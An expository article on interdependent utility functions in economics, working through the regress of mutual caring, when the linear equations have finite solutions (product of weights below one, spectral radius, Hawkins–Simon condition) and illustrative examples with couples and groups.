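# Utility functions that contain each other: when the equations of mutual benevolence have a solution

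## How one agent's utility can contain another's

In economics and decision theory, an agent's utility is a number for how good an outcome is from that agent's point of view. In the simplest models, it depends only on what the agent itself gets. In models of interdependent utility, it can also depend on how well others do. A parent's utility may rise with a child's, a rival's may fall when a competitor does well, and two friends may each be better off because the other is. When each agent's utility depends on the other's, numbers that satisfy both definitions may not exist. The mathematics is mostly linear algebra, and economists have applied it to couples, families across generations and players in games.

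### Two people, two equations

Ann and Ben go out to dinner. Ann's private payoff, v₁, is what the evening is worth to her before any concern for others comes in: the food, the company, the bill. Ben's is v₂. Each also cares how the other is doing overall. Ann's total utility, U₁, is her private payoff together with what she gains or loses from Ben's total utility, and the same goes for Ben:

U₁ = v₁ + a₁₂U₂

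U₂ = v₂ + a₂₁U₁

Ann's direct weight on Ben, a₁₂, is how much her total utility rises when his rises by one unit. A positive weight means benevolence, a negative weight means envy or spite, and a weight of zero means indifference.

To calculate Ann's total utility, we first need Ben's, which in turn requires Ann's. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) illustrates this with a dinner like this one. Ann benefits from Ben's enjoyment of the meal, but his evening is also better because she enjoys hers, and hers is better because he enjoys his, and so on. This endless chain, in which I care that you care that I care, is the regress of caring.

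Suppose the evening is worth 6 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and each puts a direct weight of ½ on the other's total utility. If each at first counts only the evening itself, their totals are 6 and 3. Ann then adds half of Ben's 3 to get 7.5, and Ben adds half of Ann's 6 to get 6. Each has used the other's old total, so they must recalculate. The next round gives 9 and 6.75, the one after that 9.375 and 7.5, and the next 9.75 and about 7.69. The changes shrink, and the totals approach 10 and 8. Recalculating from 10 and 8 changes nothing, because 6 + ½·8 = 10 and 3 + ½·10 = 8. A list of total utilities that satisfies all the equations at once is called a fixed point.

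Nobody has to go through the rounds to find it. Putting Ben's equation into Ann's gives U₁ = 6 + ½(3 + ½U₁), so ¾U₁ = 7.5 and U₁ = 10. The same substitution with the private payoffs left as letters gives

U₁ = (4/3)v₁ + (2/3)v₂

U₂ = (2/3)v₁ + (4/3)v₂

and the circle has gone: only private payoffs remain on the right. The coefficients here are reduced-form weights. A reduced-form weight is how much one agent's total utility rises when another agent's *private payoff* rises by one unit, after all the rounds of caring. Ann's direct weight on Ben is ½ and her reduced-form weight on him is 2/3. She even has a reduced-form weight of 4/3 on herself, because a better meal for Ann pleases Ben, and that pleases Ann.

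The decision analysts Bell and Keeney objected to this kind of model in 2009. According to Simon and colleagues, they argued that Ann's good meal counts once for her, again when Ben's pleasure at it comes back to her, and so on forever, so a model should let people care only about each other's private payoffs. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve for the consistent values directly, much as a game theorist solves for an equilibrium without tracing every reply to every reply. This avoids the infinite calculation, but in a sense something is still counted twice, since private payoffs of 9 have become total utilities of 18. The double counting doesn't affect which evenings Ann prefers, because that depends only on the ratio of her weights, but it would matter to someone who wanted to add Ann's and Ben's total utilities together.

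### What there is to care about

Ann's concern for Ben could attach to any of three things, and the literature uses the word "altruism" for all of them.

Ann might care about what Ben consumes. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls preferences altruistic if they increase in the material consumption of others. If money is the only good, this is much the same as caring about Ben's private payoff. With more goods, the two can differ. For example, Ann may want Ben to eat vegetables that he dislikes. Concern for another person's outcomes rather than his view of them is paternalistic.

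She might instead care about his private payoff. Her equation is then U₁ = v₁ + ½v₂, which involves no regress and gives 7.5 in the example, the same result as stopping the process above after one round.

Or she might care about his total utility, as in the two equations. Simon and colleagues call concern for private payoff "specific" altruism and concern for total utility "general" altruism. They treat both as non-paternalistic, though they think the second is truer to the idea. Hori's definition of non-paternalistic altruism, in *利他性と効用相互依存* ("Altruism and utility interdependence"), is stricter. It requires respecting other people's own standards of judgment and wanting them to do well by those standards. Formally, if two allocations of goods give Ann the same consumption and everyone else prefers the first, then Ann must prefer it too.

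Once there are three people, caring about private payoffs can fail that test. Suppose Cleo cares about Ann with a weight of ½ and has no feelings about Ben. Ann gives Ben a present that costs her 1 and is worth 5 to him. Ann's and Ben's private payoffs change from 6 and 3 to 5 and 8, and their total utilities rise from 10 and 8 to 12 and 14, so both are happier with the present given. If Cleo cares about Ann's private payoff, she is worse off by ½ and would rather Ann had kept her money, even though Ann prefers to give the present. If Cleo cares about Ann's total utility, she is better off by 1, and only then does she want what is good for Ann by Ann's own judgment. The regress comes from non-paternalistic altruism in this demanding sense, which is the sense used from here on.

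### Any number of agents

With three people there are three equations, and with n people there are n. Agent i's equation adds to vᵢ a term aᵢⱼUⱼ for every other agent j. Matrix notation packs them into one line:

U = v + AU

Here U is the column of total utilities and v is the column of private payoffs. The matrix A is a table of the direct weights, with agent i's weights on everybody in row i. Its diagonal entries, which would be the agents' weights on themselves, are zero. Entry i of the product AU is the sum of agent i's weights, each multiplied by the total utility of the agent it applies to. This sum is everything agent i gets from other agents' total utilities.

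If there were only one number on each side, u = v + au, anyone would collect the terms in u and divide: u = v/(1 − a). The matrix version does the same thing. The number 1 becomes the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and leaves any column unchanged when it multiplies it. Collecting terms gives (I − A)U = v. Division becomes multiplication by an inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by I − A:

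U = (I − A)⁻¹v

This step fails if I − A has no inverse, just as division fails when the divisor is zero. If the inverse exists, the entries of (I − A)⁻¹ are the reduced-form weights. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives the same formula for "linearly separable affection", with "base utilities" in place of private payoffs and weights that can be positive or negative.

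In their three-person example, as at the dinner once Cleo joins, two people care about each other and a third cares about one of them. With every nonzero weight at ½, the two tables look like this.

| | Direct weight on Ann | on Ben | on Cleo | Reduced-form weight on Ann | on Ben | on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | ½ | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ben | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Cleo | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

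Cleo's direct weight on Ben is zero, but her reduced-form weight on him is 1/3 because she gains through Ann when he does. Heifetz and colleagues are wary of reading too much into that figure, since it suggests that Cleo understands the whole network of friendships when she may not know that Ben exists. The worry is fair if the reduced-form weights are supposed to describe Cleo's thinking. The original equations assume much less, since she only needs to know how Ann is doing and not why.

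Hori points out that the system has the form of a Leontief input–output model, in which industries use up one another's products, as when steelmakers use coal and coal mines use steel. The planner wants to find the gross outputs that leave a given amount for consumers. Total utilities correspond to gross outputs, and private payoffs correspond to the amounts left for consumers. Conditions that economists worked out for industries in the 1940s therefore also apply to groups of people with no negative feelings toward one another.

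A modeller can also work backwards from reduced-form weights to direct ones, but Hori finds that positive reduced-form weights can imply a negative direct weight on a person's own payoff. Suppose a modeller writes down U₁ = v₁ + 2v₂ and U₂ = 2v₁ + v₂, where all the weights are positive and both people look generous. Rewriting Ann's utility in terms of Ben's total utility gives U₁ = −3v₁ + 2U₂. With Ben's total utility held fixed, any improvement in Ann's own payoff makes her worse off. Hori's definition excludes such cases as pathological. So a modeller cannot pick arbitrary weights on private payoffs and assume they describe people who value their own payoffs and care about each other's total utility.

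### A common unit

A direct weight of ½ means that one more unit of total utility for Ben is worth half a unit to Ann. This assumes that his units of utility can be compared with hers. According to Adler's *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, the dominant view in economics around the middle of the twentieth century was that such comparisons are best avoided, but many subfields now accept them. Simon and colleagues hold that every model of altruism needs some comparison of this kind, whether explicit or implicit. They make the comparison within each person's preferences, so Ann must be able to say what she would give up for Ben, but no outside judge has to decide whose gain is larger.

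The weights depend on the units in which utility is measured. If Ben's utility is measured in units a tenth of the size, his 8 becomes 80, Ann's direct weight on him falls from ½ to 1/20, and his on her rises from ½ to 5, though neither of them feels any differently. A single weight therefore measures how much one person loves another only once the units are fixed. The product of the two weights, however, stays at ¼. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) identifies the whole class of transformations that leave everyone's preferences over allocations unchanged. The equations therefore assume that the total utilities of different agents are measured on one common scale, on which a weight of ½ means the same thing whoever holds it.

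### From sympathy to circular utility

Francis Edgeworth seems to have been the first economist to put such a weight into a formula, in 1881; Hori traces the analysis back at least that far. In a footnote to his study of two parties bargaining over a contract, Edgeworth supposed that they felt some sympathy for each other, as people already did in domestic contracts and might one day in political ones. The first party would then aim to maximise its own utility plus λ times the other's, and the second would do the same with a number μ. Edgeworth called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. He concluded that sympathy shortens the contract curve, the set of settlements that the two cannot change to the advantage of both. The new curve is a stretch of the old one, and as the coefficients grow it shrinks towards the settlement with the greatest total utility for the pair.

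In present notation, Edgeworth's first party has U₁ = v₁ + λv₂. The sympathy attaches to the second party's private payoff, v₂, so there is no regress, and λ is a reduced-form weight. Hori's rewriting gives U₁ = (1 − λμ)v₁ + λU₂, where μ is the second party's weight on v₁. As λ and μ approach one, the utilitarian limit, the coefficient on v₁ falls to zero. Hori remarks that Edgeworth's argument needed the sympathy to stay within a bound, and links that bound to the trap described above.

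For a long time, economists did little with this idea. In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) notes that Jeremy Bentham listed the pleasures of benevolence among the basic human pleasures, and complains that economists lost sight of such pleasures as the theory of demand grew more rigorous. He says a few writers around 1900 put other people's attributes into utility functions but did nothing with them. In his own model, one spouse's utility depends on the other's welfare. He first assumes that the second spouse doesn't care about the first, so the dependence isn't circular. The *Journal of Political Economy* published his article directly before Barro's (1974) *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, in which each generation's utility contains that of its children. Parents care about their children but not the reverse, so this dependence isn't circular either, but the chain of generations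 has no end.

Hori credits Becker and Barro with the decisive change of method. Edgeworth, Sidney Winter in 1969, and Kenneth Arrow as late as 1981 made each person's utility depend on other people's private payoffs. Becker and Barro made it depend on other people's utilities instead, so finding the utility of each allocation meant solving a system of equations. During the 1980s, David Pearce, Miles Kimball and others studied when such systems can be solved if caring runs in both directions. Ann and Ben's system was simple to solve, but even for two people who wish each other well, this is true only while the product of their direct weights is below one.

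Whether a system of this kind makes sense depends on three things: whether it has a solution, meaning total utilities that satisfy all the equations; whether that solution is unique, since otherwise the same dinner could make the same people more or less happy; and what weights the solution implies for private payoffs.

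## Two people who love each other

Theodore Bergstrom's 1989 puzzle, *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, is about a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti as much as they love each other. Each wears thin clothes and has a hedonimeter in the abdomen, an imaginary gauge of happiness based on an idea that goes back to Edgeworth. The thin clothes presumably let each lover read the other's gauge. Romeo can then see how happy Juliet is overall, which is the only information about her that the equations require.

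With only two people the weights don't need subscripts. Let a be Romeo's direct weight on Juliet (a₁₂ in the general notation) and b her direct weight on him (a₂₁):

U₁ = v₁ + aU₂

U₂ = v₂ + bU₁

Both weights are positive throughout this section, which leaves spite aside.

### Why the product matters

Putting Juliet's equation into Romeo's gives U₁ = v₁ + av₂ + abU₁. Collecting the U₁ terms gives (1 − ab)U₁ = v₁ + av₂, so as long as ab isn't exactly one,

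U₁ = (v₁ + av₂)/(1 − ab)

U₂ = (v₂ + bv₁)/(1 − ab)

This is quick, but it doesn't explain where 1 − ab comes from. For that, it helps to follow a single improvement through the regress. Suppose Romeo gets a better sauce, worth one extra unit of private payoff. Juliet sees his gauge go up by 1 and gains b. Romeo sees hers go up by b and gains a times that, or ab. She then gains another ab², he gains another (ab)², and so on. Romeo's total gain is

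1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …

This is a geometric series because each round trip to Juliet and back multiplies the last gain by ab. The first n terms add up to (1 − (ab)ⁿ)/(1 − ab). If ab is below one, (ab)ⁿ approaches zero and the sum approaches 1/(1 − ab). If Juliet gets the better sauce instead, Romeo's first gain is a, and the same round trips bring his total gain to a/(1 − ab). Substitution gave the same two reduced-form weights.

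Whether the series converges depends on the product of the two weights, because every gain passes through both people. If Romeo puts a weight of 3 on Juliet and she puts 0.1 on him, each round trip returns only 0.3 of the gain that started it, so the series converges even though his weight is above 1.

Let each lover's private payoff be the square root of the number of forkfuls eaten, as in Heifetz and colleagues' version of the spaghetti puzzle, so that each forkful adds less than the one before. Romeo eats 9 forkfuls and Juliet eats 36, so v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 6. He puts a weight of 0.8 on Juliet's utility and she puts 0.5 on his, so ab = 0.4. The formulas give U₁ = 7.8/0.6 = 13 and U₂ = 7.5/0.6 = 12.5. These values satisfy both equations, since 3 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 13 and 6 + 0.5 × 13 = 12.5.

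Repeated rounds lead to the same totals, as they did for Ann and Ben. Romeo begins 10 short of his final 13, is 4 short after two rounds and 1.6 short after four, so the gap is multiplied by ab every two rounds. Mistakes shrink toward zero in the same way. If Juliet reads Romeo's gauge one unit too high, her own total is off by 0.5, which puts his off by 0.4 in the next round. Heifetz and colleagues regard it as a plausible requirement for a solution that if people slightly misjudge each other's utilities, repeated reassessment should bring them back.

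### What the regress changes

As with Ann, the regress enlarges Romeo's total utility without changing which dinners he prefers. If he cared only about Juliet's private payoff, his utility would be v₁ + av₂. The regress divides this by 1 − ab, which is the same for every dinner and positive whenever ab is below one. In both cases, one unit of Juliet's private payoff is worth a units of his own to him. In the example, a is 0.8, so he would give up one unit of his own private payoff if it brought Juliet more than 1.25 units.

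Romeo's exchange rate does not depend on b either. If Juliet's weight on Romeo rises from 0.5 to 1.2, ab becomes 0.96 and the divisor falls from 0.6 to 0.04. For the same dinner, Romeo's total utility rises from 13 to 195 and Juliet's rises to 240. But he still gives up one unit for her only if she gains more than 1.25. Anyone who watched Romeo divide spaghetti with Juliet could work out a from his choices, but would learn nothing about b or whether the regress exists.

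Even the enlargement depends on how one writes the equations. Simon and colleagues make each person's two weights add up to one, so that Romeo's total utility is αv₁ + (1 − α)U₂ and Juliet's is βv₂ + (1 − β)U₁. Solving these equations gives weights on the private payoffs that also add up to one. With α and β both at ½, Romeo ends up with a weight of 2/3 on his own private payoff and 1/3 on hers, so his total utility is a weighted average that always lies between the two. In their model, two people who endlessly share each other's pleasure end up equally happy only if their private payoffs were equal to begin with.

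In this version, however, Romeo's exchange rate is (1 − α)β/α, which depends on Juliet. With α at ½, it is 1 if she is entirely selfish and ½ if she is as loving as he is. Under this convention, a more loving Juliet puts less weight on her own dinner, so a better plate of spaghetti adds less to her happiness, which is what Romeo cares about. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, reports a similar effect: a loss hurts a selfish partner more than a loving one, who takes some comfort in the other's gain. In this report's notation, Juliet's own payoff always has a coefficient of one, so changing b changes only her feelings about Romeo.

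More love can also make both of them worse off. If a rises slightly, Romeo's total utility changes at the rate U₂/(1 − ab) and Juliet's at b times that. Both rates have the sign of U₂, so a little more love from Romeo helps them both if Juliet is happy and hurts them both if she is miserable. Suppose the dinner is worth 3 to him and −6 to her. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.5, their totals are 0.75 and about −5.6. If a rises to 0.8, they fall to −3 and −7.5, because he shares more of her misery and his lower total reduces hers. This result depends on where zero is on the scale, unlike the results about choosing between dinners.

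### When the product reaches one

When ab = 1, the equation (1 − ab)U₁ = v₁ + av₂ becomes 0 = v₁ + av₂. If both people enjoy their dinner, the right-hand side is positive and there is no solution. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) takes an example of this from a 1983 paper by David Pearce. Each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, so each would have to be one unit happier than the other. If both start at 1 and keep recalculating, their utilities rise to 2, 3, 4 and so on without limit.

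If v₁ + av₂ is zero, there are infinitely many solutions. For example, if both weights are one and the dinner is worth 2 to Romeo and −2 to Juliet, both equations require only that Romeo be 2 units happier than Juliet. Totals of 2 and 0 satisfy them, as do 102 and 100. Reassessment doesn't lead to a particular solution. If it starts from the private payoffs, the totals go from 2 and −2 to 0 and 0, then back to 2 and −2, and keep alternating.

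Above one, the formula works again but gives strange answers. Another of Pearce's examples has both weights equal to 2. The solution is

U₁ = −(v₁ + 2v₂)/3

U₂ = −(v₂ + 2v₁)/3

and every reduced-form weight is negative. If each dinner is worth 1, both totals are −1. If Romeo drops his plate and his private payoff falls to 0, his total rises to −2/3 and Juliet's to −1/3. Two people who enjoy spaghetti and want each other to be happy are both better off with less of it. Ray and Vohra call the solution "absurd".

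A graph with Romeo's total on the horizontal axis and Juliet's on the vertical axis shows how the signs flip. Each equation is a straight line, Romeo's with slope 1/a and Juliet's with slope b, and the solution is the point where they cross. When ab is less than 1, her line is flatter than his, and for a pleasant dinner they cross where both totals are positive. As ab grows toward 1, the lines become closer to parallel and the crossing moves further out. With private payoffs of 1 and equal weights, both totals are 10 at a weight of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At a weight of 1, the lines are parallel and never meet. Above 1, they cross where both totals are negative, so a weight of 1.01 gives −100 and a weight of 2 gives −1.

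With both weights at 2, Romeo's gains from the better sauce are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + …, which has no finite sum. If we assume that it has a finite sum S, then S = 1 + 4S, which again gives S = −1/3. Solving by substitution relies on the same unchecked assumption that the totals are finite.

### A limit or a fixed point

Whether totals of −1 should count as Romeo and Juliet's utilities depends on what one takes the equations to define.

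Jamison defines total utility as the limit of a process in which everyone starts with their private payoffs and repeatedly recalculates in light of the others' results. If there is no limit, there is no total utility. He justifies this definition using the case with payoffs of 1 and weights of 2, where the rounds go 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and keep growing. Jamison thinks this growth is right, since each lover gets happier and happier contemplating the other, and he finds the fixed point of −1 unreasonable. He also proves that whenever the limit exists it satisfies the original equations, so one can still solve them by substitution after checking that the rounds converge.

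For two people with linear feelings, he checks this with a matrix. He puts the two totals and the number 1 in a column, so that multiplying by the matrix carries out one round, and then works out the powers of the matrix. Every second round adds another factor of ab, and the powers converge if the absolute value of ab is below one. He allows only individual weights between −1 and 1, which is stricter than the proof needs, because his definition requires a limit for every pairing of types, including two people of the same type. If both people had a weight of 2, ab would be 4 and the powers would not converge.

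The alternative is to treat total utilities as whatever numbers satisfy the equations. Jamison attributes this approach to Bergstrom, and Simon and colleagues also take it when they solve for consistent values directly. Their method only requires that the product of the weights differ from one, so a product of 4 works as well as a product of ¼. A total utility of −1 for each lover is consistent, because each gets 1 from dinner and loses 2 from the other being at −1. More spaghetti would still make Romeo happier *if Juliet's total utility stayed the same*, which is all that his equation stipulates, but her total changes too.

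Hardly anyone defends the −1 in practice, though. Bergstrom limits his general theory to systems he regards as well behaved. Simon and colleagues note that one can require that the product not exceed one, and they doubt that a decision analyst would ever get weights that violate this from a real person. Ray and Vohra exclude such cases through their definition of coherence, which requires utilities to stay bounded and exactly one solution to exist for every choice of actions. Pearce's lovers have exactly one solution but don't meet the boundedness requirement. Ray and Vohra still say they don't want to dismiss such cases out of hand.

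Pearce's own objection was that no plausible process of adjustment leads to the solution. If Romeo's private payoff falls by 1, the formula makes both totals rise. But his total should at first fall by 1, which lowers Juliet's by 2, which lowers his by a further 4, and, in Pearce's words, "this downward spiral does not converge".

This seems a stronger argument than Jamison's definition, because it doesn't depend on where the lovers start. If they are already close to −1, with both gauges reading −0.9, the next readings are −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, and they keep climbing. If both read −1.1, they go to −1.2, −1.4, −1.8 and keep falling. So −1 divides runaway joy from runaway misery, and a couple could stay there only if neither ever misread the other even slightly. Slower adjustment doesn't help. If each lover moves only a tenth of the way to the new value each round, −0.9 becomes −0.89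 instead of −0.8, which is still a move away from −1.

The limit definition also has a problem. When the product of the weights is above one, the utilities grow to infinity over the rounds for every dinner that both lovers enjoy, so they can't be used to rank a good dinner against a better one. Presumably even couples who are deeply in love can make that comparison. If so, linear equations with such weights describe them badly, whichever definition is used.

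### How much love is too much depends on the units

It is sufficient, but not necessary, that a and b are both below one, meaning that each person cares about the other less than about themselves. This comparison is meaningful only if the two people's utilities are measured on a common scale.

Measuring Ben's utility in smaller units changed both weights at his dinner with Ann, but not their product. In general, multiplying all of Juliet's utility numbers by k changes Romeo's weight to a/k and hers to kb, and the product is still ab. If k is the square root of a/b, both weights equal the square root of ab. So if the product is below one, some choice of scale puts both weights below one, and if the product is above one, no choice does.

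Heifetz and colleagues noticed that the choice of units matters for Ray and Vohra's boundedness condition. The condition requires that, once utilities are large enough, a round of reassessment reduce the largest absolute value among them. With a = 2 and b = ¼, the product is ½, so the series converges. But if Romeo is at 0 and Juliet at 1,000, the next round puts Romeo at about 2,000, and the couple fail the test. Multiplying Juliet's numbers by 3 changes the weights to 2/3 and 3/4. Her 1,000 becomes 3,000, Romeo still goes to about 2,000, and the couple pass. Rescaling doesn't change anyone's feelings, so the failure came from the units.

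Jamison shows that in the linear model, multiplying everyone's private payoffs by the same positive number only changes the units and leaves all preferences between outcomes as they were. Adding a constant to anyone's payoffs also leaves preferences unchanged. Multiplying only one person's payoffs while the weights stay fixed changes what the dinner is worth to that person, and this can change preferences. If Juliet's private payoffs triple while a remains 0.8, Romeo becomes willing to give up three times as much for the same extra forkfuls on her plate.

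Once there is a common scale, a weight below one means that Romeo would rather have a unit of private payoff himself than have it go to Juliet. Whether his weight is below one depends on how his units compare with hers, but whether the product ab is below one does not.

### After you

The same threshold appears in a puzzle that doesn't involve infinite series. *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange* (Bergstrom, 1971) describes two people who disagree because each wants the other to have the better part.

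Suppose Romeo ranks dinners by v₁ + av₂ and Juliet ranks them by v₂ + bv₁. If ab is below one, the regress leads to these rankings. If ab is above one, the lovers can have these rankings only if they care directly about each other's private payoffs. They share ten forkfuls, and each private payoff is the square root of that person's share, as before. In Romeo's favourite division, Juliet gets a² times as much as he does, and in Juliet's, he gets b² times as much as she does.

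| a | b | ab | Romeo's favourite division (Romeo / Juliet) | Juliet's favourite division (Romeo / Juliet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ¼ | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 |
| 2 | ¼ | ½ | 2 / 8 | 0.6 / 9.4 |
| 2 | ½ | 1 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 / 8 | 8 / 2 |

In the top row each wants the larger share, as in an ordinary disagreement. With weights of 2 and ¼, Romeo is very generous, but Juliet still wants more than he offers. With weights of 2 and ½, they agree about every choice, not only this dinner, because v₁ + 2v₂ is twice ½v₁ + v₂. In the bottom row Romeo tries to give Juliet more of the food, and she tries to give it back.

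The square roots aren't essential. Romeo will give up as many as *a* units of his own private payoff for one more unit of Juliet's. Juliet loses *b* for every unit he loses, so she thinks the trade is worthwhile only if it costs him less than 1/*b*. He is willing to give up more than she is willing to accept exactly when *a* is greater than 1/*b*, or *ab* is greater than 1.

Such a couple is a problem for a theory of voluntary gifts. If they start with five forkfuls each, he wants to give her three and she wants to give three back, and no division leaves both content to stop giving. Bergstrom showed that if we assume this case doesn't occur, a competitive equilibrium with voluntary gifts between the two exists.

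## A group in which everyone cares about everyone

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each put a direct weight of 0.6 on each of the other two. Any two of them alone would be well inside the limit for a couple, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. But with all three, the totals keep growing without limit. If dinner is worth 1 to each of them, their totals go from 1 to 2.2, then 3.64, then 5.37, and so on. Ann's pleasure comes back to her through Ben, through Cleo, and through the two of them in turn, so a condition for a group has to count all of these routes.

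### Four tests that agree

Putting the equation U = v + AU into its own right-hand side again and again gives

U = v + Av + A²v + A³v + …

The powers of A keep track of the routes. The entry of A² in Ann's row and Cleo's column adds up the products of the weights along every two-step route from Ann to Cleo. The entry of A³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. If the series I + A + A² + … has a finite sum, that sum is the table of reduced-form weights, (I − A)⁻¹. Ann's reduced-form weight on Cleo is then the total weight of all the routes by which Cleo's good fortune can reach Ann. In a finite group with no negative weights, three other conditions hold exactly when this series converges. (An endless line of generations needs more care.)

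The most compact of them uses eigenvalues. Some patterns of gains are simply multiplied by a constant from one round of caring to the next. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of A, and the constant is its eigenvalue. If all three friends gain 1, each gains 1.2 in the next round, so 1.2 is an eigenvalue. If Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 1, then in the next round Ann loses 0.6, Ben gains 0.6 and Cleo feels no difference, so −0.6 is another. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 1.2. It determines how fast gains grow or shrink in the long run, and the series converges if it is below one. A couple's eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of ab, which is why convergence depended on the product ab for Romeo and Juliet. The spectral radius can be estimated quickly by adding up the weights that each agent puts on others, because it always lies between the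 smallest and the largest of these sums.

Someone who solves the equations by hand meets the condition in another form. Putting Ann's equation into Ben's leaves his total multiplied by 1 − a₁₂a₂₁, and he has to divide by that. After both substitutions, Cleo's divisor is the determinant of I − A divided by Ben's divisor. For three people the determinant is

1 − a₁₂a₂₁ − a₁₃a₃₁ − a₂₃a₃₂ − a₁₂a₂₃a₃₁ − a₁₃a₃₂a₂₁

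or one minus the three round trips and the two circular tours. The Hawkins–Simon condition requires the determinant to be positive for the first person, for the first two, for the first three, and so on up to the whole group. David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published it in 1949 for the input–output models that Hori compared with altruism. The three friends fail it, because 1 − 3(0.36) − 2(0.216) is −0.512.

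A principal minor is the determinant for part of the group, ignoring everyone else. The smaller ones matter because the determinant for the whole group can be positive even when part of the group is in a runaway spiral. Suppose two couples have never met, and all weights inside each couple equal 2. Each couple is in a runaway spiral and has a determinant of 1 − 4 = −3, but the four people together have a determinant of (−3) × (−3) = 9. Simon and colleagues require only that the determinant for the whole group not be zero, a condition these couples meet. Bergstrom's version adds coherence, which Simon and colleagues equate with positive principal minors.

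The last condition, that I − A has a dominant diagonal, holds if one can choose units of utility in which each agent's weights on all the others sum to less than one. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.9 on her grown child Ben and 0.6 on his sister Cleo, while every other weight in the family is 0.2. Ann's weights sum to 1.5 in these units. If everyone's private payoff is 1, the equations give total utilities of 4.6 for Ann and 2.4 for each child. We can use these totals as new units, so that one new unit equals 4.6 old ones for Ann and 2.4 for each child. Ann's weights then become 0.47 and 0.31, which sum to 0.78, and each child's weights sum to 0.58, so the family meets the condition.

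The same trick shows why the conditions agree. If the series converges, let everyone's private payoff be 1 and call agent i's total hᵢ. Agent i then gets hᵢ − 1 from the others. If each agent i's total is measured in units of hᵢ, agent i's weights sum to 1 − 1/hᵢ, which is below one. Conversely, suppose that in some units nobody's weights sum to more than 0.9. Then nobody's gain in one round can exceed 0.9 times the largest gain in the round before, so the series converges.

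If all the minors are positive, so is every divisor, and solving the equations involves only adding non-negative quantities and dividing by positive ones. Private payoffs of 1 then produce positive totals, which supply the units. The converse follows from raising all the weights in proportion from zero to their actual values. Each minor starts at 1 and could reach zero only if some part of the group had an eigenvalue of exactly one. A spectral radius below one rules this out, so the minors stay positive.

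Bergstrom showed that economists can study well-behaved systems of benevolent utilities using the theory of dominant diagonals. He also showed which changes to the utility functions leave preferences over allocations unchanged. Besides changing the units, one could replace Ben's total utility with its cube, as long as everyone who cares about Ben takes the cube root before applying a weight. A good condition shouldn't depend on the choice of units, and the dominant-diagonal condition doesn't, because it requires only that suitable units exist.

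With negative weights, the principal minors of I − A can all be positive even when the spectral radius of A is not below one. Suppose Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet and she resents him with a weight of −1. The determinant is 1 + 2 = 3, so the principal minors are positive and the equations have one solution. But a gain of 1 for Romeo lowers Juliet's utility by 1, which lowers his by 2, which raises hers by 2, and the swings keep growing. A matrix whose principal minors are all positive is called a P-matrix. Heifetz and colleagues prove their results for any system in which I − A is a P-matrix, and point out that this condition is weaker than a spectral radius below one. It means that if everyone's utility is shifted away from the solution, at least one person's feelings fail to reinforce the shift. They first called the condition "non-explosive mutual affection", but Romeo and Juliet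 satisfy it here and their swings still grow. In their January 2026 revision they call it "non-reinforcing mutual affection", which fits better. All weights from here on are zero or positive.

### Equal weights and the approach to impartiality

In a group of n people who all put the same weight a on one another, no matrices are needed. Let S be the sum of everyone's total utilities and V the sum of their private payoffs. Ann gets a times the utility of everyone but herself, so U₁ = v₁ + a(S − U₁), or

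(1 + a)U₁ = v₁ + aS

Adding these equations for all n people gives (1 + a)S = V + naS, so S = V/(1 − (n − 1)a). The group's total utility S is finite and positive only if a is below 1/(n − 1). Two people can care about each other with any weight below 1, five people with any weight below 1/4, and eleven with any weight below 1/10. In a group of any size, the weights each person places on the others add up to (n − 1)a, and this sum must be below 1.

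Putting S back into Ann's equation gives her reduced-form weights. For three people with a = 0.4, her weight on her own private payoff is 2.143 and her weight on each friend's is 1.429. The ratio between them is two thirds. In general it is

a/(1 − (n − 2)a)

This is the weight Ann puts on Ben's private payoff relative to her own. For a couple it equals a, with or without the regress. For three people with a direct weight of 0.4, it is 0.67, so the regress makes Ann noticeably more generous.

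The extra weight comes from routes through Cleo. Routes that return to Ann on the way increase her weight on herself and her weight on Ben by the same factor, so they don't affect the ratio. The ratio is therefore the total weight of the routes from Ann to Ben that never return to Ann. In a couple, the only such route is the direct step. In the trio, Ann can also reach Ben through Cleo, with weight 0.4², or go to Ben, on to Cleo and back to Ben, with weight 0.4³, and so on. These weights add up to 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67.

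The effect is larger in larger groups. In the table below, each person places a total direct weight of 0.8 on the others, divided equally among them.

| People in the group | Direct weight on each other person | Reduced-form weight on each, relative to oneself | The same, for all the others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 2.86 |
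| 101 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 3.85 |

In the last row, Ann would give up to 3.85 units of her own private payoff to bring one unit to each of the other hundred people, though her direct weights on them add up to only 0.8. Reading the direct weights as weights on private payoffs would underestimate her generosity by a factor of almost five.

As a rises towards 1/(n − 1), the ratio rises towards 1. With a = 0.49 in a group of three, Ann's reduced-form weights are about 17.1 on herself and 16.4 on each friend. A ratio of 1 would mean complete impartiality, with everyone ranking outcomes by the sum of private payoffs. A group can come arbitrarily close to this but can't reach it, because the total utilities are infinite at the bound. Beyond the bound, the solution makes no sense, as with the couple. With a = 0.6, for example, Ann's weights are −1.25 on herself and −1.875 on each friend.

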